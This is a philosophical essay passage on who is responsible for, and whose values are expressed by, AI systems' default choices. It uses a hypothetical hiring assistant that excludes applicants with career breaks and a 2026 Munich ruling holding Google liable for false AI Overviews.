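Carro and Lagnado describe their approach as descriptive, not prescriptive. Stuart and Kneer say that evidence of people blaming machines would not settle whether machines are proper objects of blame. They add that if blaming machines became widespread, it would eventually gain moral and legal significance even if it were a mistake. Killoran and Park value blaming machines as a clue to what went wrong.

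Even if human practices determine who is responsible, someone would still have to decide which of Brown's two ratings, 50 or 28, was fair.

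## What each answer implies about whose values the defaults express

Blaming someone for an AI system's choice may not settle whose values the choice expressed. Suppose a manager at an engineering firm tells an AI hiring assistant to "shortlist the best candidates" from 200 applications. The assistant drops all 30 applicants who have had a career break, including Helen, who spent three years looking after her father and is better qualified than most of the ten people on the shortlist. Nobody told the assistant how to treat career breaks. The manager is the user, a recruitment software company is the operator, and the assistant runs on a model from another company, the developer.

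The shortlist treats an unbroken career as part of what makes someone a good engineer, which many people would dispute. Each answer to the question of blame suggests a different owner for that view:

| Who is to blame | Whose values the default would express | What that would mean for the shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The user's, because staying silent adopts the default | The manager has accepted that career breaks make people worse candidates |
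| The operator | The operator's, because deploying the system adopts its defaults | The software company is selling that view of merit |
| The developer | The developer's, because the default is its policy | The developer has decided how every employer using the model will treat career breaks |
| The system | The system's own | The assistant itself holds career breaks against people |
| No one | No one's | The exclusion is an accident with no view of merit behind it |

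Someone who blames several parties would have to add that they share a view of career breaks or that each supplied part of it.

It matters a lot whether these inferences are sound. If customers adopt a default by staying silent, an operator can count everyone who never complained as a supporter, and if the default expresses no one's values, nobody has to defend it.

### Blame as a response to someone's judgment

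The inferences look strongest if blame is a response to what an act reveals about a person. Gary Watson developed the idea of attributability in a debate with the philosopher Susan Wolf, who thought that tracing an act to someone's values gave only a superficial kind of responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Watson replied that such acts often disclose a person's "fundamental evaluative orientation", which matters a great deal to everyone who deals with them. He agreed with Wolf that holding someone accountable may require more. Attributionists such as T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith deny this. They hold that it is enough for the act to reflect the person's judgment, even if a bad upbringing shaped that judgment.

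Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that people are morally responsible for something if and only if it is rationally connected to their evaluative judgments, meaning their views about what counts as a reason for what. The test is whether it makes sense to ask them to justify it. It makes sense to ask a manager to justify her low opinion of career breaks, but not her height. Whether she deserves criticism for that opinion depends on whether it breaches a moral norm.

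If this is right, nobody is to blame for dropping Helen unless dropping her reflects their judgment, so blame and authorship go together. But the manager may be to blame for never asking how the assistant would choose. Smith thinks people are responsible for what they notice and for many of their unintentional omissions, because these usually reflect what they consider important. The manager's failure to ask may show that she cared more about saving an afternoon than about treating 200 people fairly. That is a poor judgment, but it has nothing to do with career breaks, so she might deserve blame for it even if she would be horrified to learn about the filter.

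An attributionist can therefore blame the user without claiming that she adopted the default by staying silent. The attributionist need only claim that something the user did or failed to do reflects her judgment, and finding out what that judgment was takes further evidence. Similarly, the operator's decision to sell the assistant shows that the company thought it good enough to sell, but the company may never have considered career breaks.

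A default can express a developer's values even if it conflicts with the developer's published principles. Smith describes a person who sincerely believes in equality but still takes someone's race as a reason not to hire them. The person is answerable for that reaction, because the beliefs people profess don't settle what they treat as a reason. If a developer promises fair treatment but keeps releasing models that its own tests show to be unfair to carers, the releases are better evidence of its priorities than the promise. A single tendency that the developer never noticed is much weaker evidence, especially since annotators' own judgments can give a model priorities that nobody wrote down.

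For the default to express the system's own values, it would have to make sense to ask the assistant to justify the shortlist. The assistant would produce a justification, but one composed afterwards may have little to do with why it dropped Helen. Wolf's imagined case of JoJo suggests that the assistant might not be to blame even if it met the conditions for agency and really did hold career breaks against people. An evil dictator raised JoJo to be a sadistic tyrant like himself. JoJo's cruelty expresses values he is happy with, but Wolf argued that it may be unfair to hold him responsible because his upbringing left him unable to see that cruelty is wrong. Attributionists would still blame JoJo for his cruelty.

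### Owing repair for a choice one would have rejected

Accountability depends less on whose values an act expresses. In *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, Levy describes it as a matter of whether sanctions are fair. Their fairness can depend on what people promised, what they could have prevented and what they stood to gain.

Suppose the engineering firm has a written policy of welcoming people back from career breaks, and the manager once took one herself. The shortlist conflicts with what both of them believe. Helen can still demand that the firm reconsider her application, and the firm can't justify refusing by saying that it doesn't share the assistant's view of merit. It invited her to apply, undertook to assess her application and then gave that task to software. It owes her repair for a choice it would have rejected, even though the choice is no evidence of its attitude to carers.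 It may owe her this without deserving blame if it took proper care, much as Kiener thinks a careful person can owe an answer. But it also deserves blame if it never checked how the assistant worked.

Smith wouldn't count this as a separate kind of responsibility, because she regards accountability as answerability in cases where someone has violated an obligation to others. On her theory, the firm must justify its own decision to delegate, and its duty to reconsider Helen would need some other basis, such as the terms on which it advertised the job. Much of this disagreement is about how to classify the duty. The duty doesn't show, on either account, that the firm looks down on career breaks.

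Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, describes a similar case. A company trains a hiring system on its past records to predict who will be a "high performer". A recruiter reviews the system's ranking and can override it at any time, and the company can name her as the person who approved each decision. But she has never examined the definition of merit built into the ranking. Walton concludes that she controls the decision without being its author. (Walton also calls her "attributable", but means only that the decision can be traced to her, which is not how Watson uses the word.)

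On this account, such a decision has a human author only if people use their own judgment when they choose the system's purpose, set standards for its output, check the output, accept it, and stand behind the final version. Walton warns that this becomes harder as systems improve, because a good record makes it reasonable to defer to the system, and people stop feeling any need to check.

Walton's recruiter can be to blame for accepting a standard she never examined, even if nobody at the company chose that standard. So a person can deserve blame for the effects of a default that doesn't express their values.

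Suppose instead that the developer decided, after careful thought, that its model should give some weight to recent experience. It tested the model on thousands of applications and found the results fair. Helen's application was in an unusual format that made the model misread her dates, and no reasonable test would have revealed the problem. Perhaps nobody is to blame for her exclusion, but the preference for recent experience still expresses the developer's view of merit, which the developer can defend.

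A default that nobody planned may also reflect somebody's values. If the model learned from the decisions of managers who turned down people with career breaks, the shortlist reflects their preference. Those managers may have retired before anyone built the assistant, so it would be absurd to blame them for what happened to Helen. But the filter is still based on a view of merit, and calling it a mere accident would make it sound neutral when it counts against people who stopped work to care for a child or a parent.

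### When silence is endorsement

Silence sometimes amounts to agreement. In the 1970s, the philosopher A. John Simmons gave the example of a chairman who announces that the next board meeting will be on a Tuesday instead of the usual Thursday, and asks whether anyone objects. The members agree by saying nothing, because they know what the chairman is proposing, know he is asking them, and can object just by speaking up. The manager's silence about career breaks is different because nobody proposed the filter to her.

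A user rarely gets an explicit proposal like the chairman's, so a test for defaults has to be a little looser. It seems fair to treat silence as endorsement if the user:

- knew about the default;
- could have changed it without unreasonable effort; and
- had a reason to attend to it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* gives some support for the first and last of these. It lists things a person might have to be aware of to be responsible for an act, including that they are doing it and that it has some moral significance.

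A user can have access to information about a default without knowing about it. A manager who has seen a setting labelled "prefer continuous employment" knows about the filter, but one who accepted 40 pages of terms without reading them does not, even if page 31 mentioned it. She may be to blame for carelessness, but she can't have endorsed a filter she had never heard of. One can therefore blame careless users and still deny that the default expresses their values.

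If the manager could have switched off the filter by typing "ignore career breaks", her silence is some evidence that she approves of it. That evidence is much weaker if the assistant tends to disregard the instruction or her employer doesn't let her change the filter. She could still have refused to use the assistant, but people put up with faults in useful things without approving of them, as commuters do with crowded trains.

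The last condition excludes trivial choices. A manager who knows that the assistant prints its headings in blue and doesn't change them hasn't taken a position on the color. The filter on career breaks deserves her attention because it can keep people from getting a job for a reason that may have little to do with how well they would do it.

A user who meets all three conditions may still not share the view behind the default. Simmons's board members, for example, may dislike Tuesdays. A user's silence shows what she was willing to accept, which often reflects worse on her than what she believes. A manager who knows about the filter, and leaves it on because she has to finish by five o'clock, has decided that finishing on time matters more than giving carers a fair chance. She should have to justify the exclusion as her own choice, but she need not believe that carers make worse engineers.

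The same test applies to operators and developers. A company that sells hiring software can submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in a career break. If it finds the filter, it can correct it by adding a line to the assistant's instructions, and it has an obvious reason to do so because its customers are paying for fair selection. If it sells the assistant unchanged, it adopts the default by deploying it. The developer of a general-purpose model may never have looked at career breaks, but it also adopts the default if it discovers the tendency and decides not to correct it when it could. A company can therefore have endorsed some of a product's defaults and not others.

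The test also limits what an operator can infer from its customers' behaviour. If 500 firms use the assistant and none has switched off the filter, they might all approve of it, or hardly any of them might know it exists. The operator could find out by asking each new customer how to treat career breaks before the assistant draws up its first shortlist. Customers who answered would be expressing their own view, and the assistant would no longer have to choose for them.

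### The Munich ruling on Google's AI summaries

A German court had to decide whether a company is responsible for statements that nobody at the company made. In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a publisher's online shop, Verlagshaus24, together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. An AI Overview, a summary written by Google's AI, appeared above the ordinary results. It began with "Yes", described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, and advised readers what to do. It also linked the publisher to unrelated companies. The first source it cited didn't mention the publisher.

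On 28 May, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making most of these claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The judges held that the overview was Google's own statement because it summarised the search results in new words and under its own headings, and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. They also reasoned that Google had introduced the AI and that only Google could influence its algorithms. Treating the overview like ordinary search results, they added, would leave victims without adequate protection, since they couldn't sue the linked websites for claims those websites had never made.

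The false connections were errors, not gap-filling choices. But the search was just a name and a suggested word, and nothing in it called for the verdict and list of recommendations that the AI gave. The judges relied on that format when they decided that the text was Google's own.

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that people generally remain liable for a statement even if further research could refute it. They also pointed out that the overviews would be far less useful if everyone had to check them. An overview is still Google's statement, even if a reader was careless to believe it without checking.

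The judges then weighed the publishers' rights against Google's freedom of expression. They gave Google's freedom less weight because an AI had generated the opinion, so it was "not an expression of a conviction held by the persons making the statement". They held Google responsible for the overview as its own statement, while denying that it expressed what anyone at Google thought.

This separation is easy to accept in law because, according to the official German text, LG München I (2026), this kind of liability doesn't depend on fault. The ruling therefore can't refute Smith's theory, which is about moral responsibility. But it shows that a court can hold a company liable for its AI's statements without first deciding whose values they express.

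*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes what the AI did as "authorship rather than retrieval". That is accurate if an author is whoever composes a text, but not if an author must also mean what the text says. The legal test depends mostly on whether a reasonable user would think the company had taken responsibility for the content.

Four days later, a Berlin court reached a different result about the same feature. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two rulings, a perfume company had complained about overviews that used its brand names to point people to cheaper imitations. The Berlin judges found that Google wasn't using the trademarks in its own commercial communication, because the text reflected the search results below it and users would see it as a search aid. Google's values presumably hadn't changed in four days,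 but the overviews read differently and the cases involved different areas of law. Whether a court treats a text as a company's own is therefore a poor guide to what the company values.

Google's conduct after the publishers complained is better evidence. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) reports that the publishers' lawyer wrote on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process the complaint by email and referred them to an online form. On 10 February, a search still produced a similar overview. The judges noted that Google could have compared the overview with its sources but had not, even after the complaints. By then Google had been warned and had both the means and a good reason to check the warning, which comes close to meeting the conditions for endorsement. But eight days is a short time for a company that receives a huge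 number of complaints, and other versions of the overview later warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. If Google had left the claims up for a year, it could hardly have argued that they were only the work of an algorithm.

### Claiming good defaults and disowning bad ones

Google plans to appeal. *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026) reports that the company described the case as one of "specific and narrow errors" and said the overwhelming majority of its overviews were accurate. Google also says it designed the overviews to "reflect" information that already exists on the web (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). Together, these statements come close to crediting Google for the overviews' accuracy while attributing their content to other people.

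In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) makes a convincing argument about accountability. He objects to companies that honour their AI's statements only when it suits them. He points out that a company would be liable for inaccurate summaries if it had hired people to write them, and thinks that excusing it because it used AI would give businesses a reason to replace careful people with error-prone software.

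Authorship is different, because a company can sometimes honestly claim only the good results. A hospital that saves 95 of every 100 heart patients was trying to save all of them, so only the survivals reflect its aims, although it must be ready to explain every death. Likewise, a developer that trained its model to treat career breaks fairly, and tested whether it did, can say that the fair shortlists express its values and that Helen's was a failure, though it still has to answer for that failure.

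The claim becomes dishonest when a company applies different standards to good and bad defaults. Suppose nobody at the developer had thought about career breaks, and the model happened to treat them fairly. The developer would have been lucky and would deserve no credit for fairness. If it claimed credit anyway because it had made the model, it would also have to accept blame for an unfair default. Likewise, a company that attributes its system's harmful choices to the system's own values would have to give the system credit for the helpful ones.

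A company also can't disown its decision to tolerate errors, even if it can disown each error. Schneier cites tests from early 2026 in which AI Overviews contained mistakes about 10% of the time. He calculates from Google's five trillion searches a year that it produces 16,000 faulty summaries every second. That figure is too high, because it assumes that every search produces an overview, but the true number must still be very large. Google presumably doesn't believe the false claims in those summaries. But by offering a feature it knows will sometimes be wrong, it judges that the convenience is worth the mistakes, including mistakes about people who never used the feature. That judgment is Google's own, and the publishers could fairly ask Google to defend it.

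Helen could ask the same of the developer. Suppose its tests had shown that one shortlist in 50 unfairly excluded people with career breaks, and it had released the model anyway. She could conclude that it had found that much unfairness to people like her acceptable, but not that it thought badly of carers.
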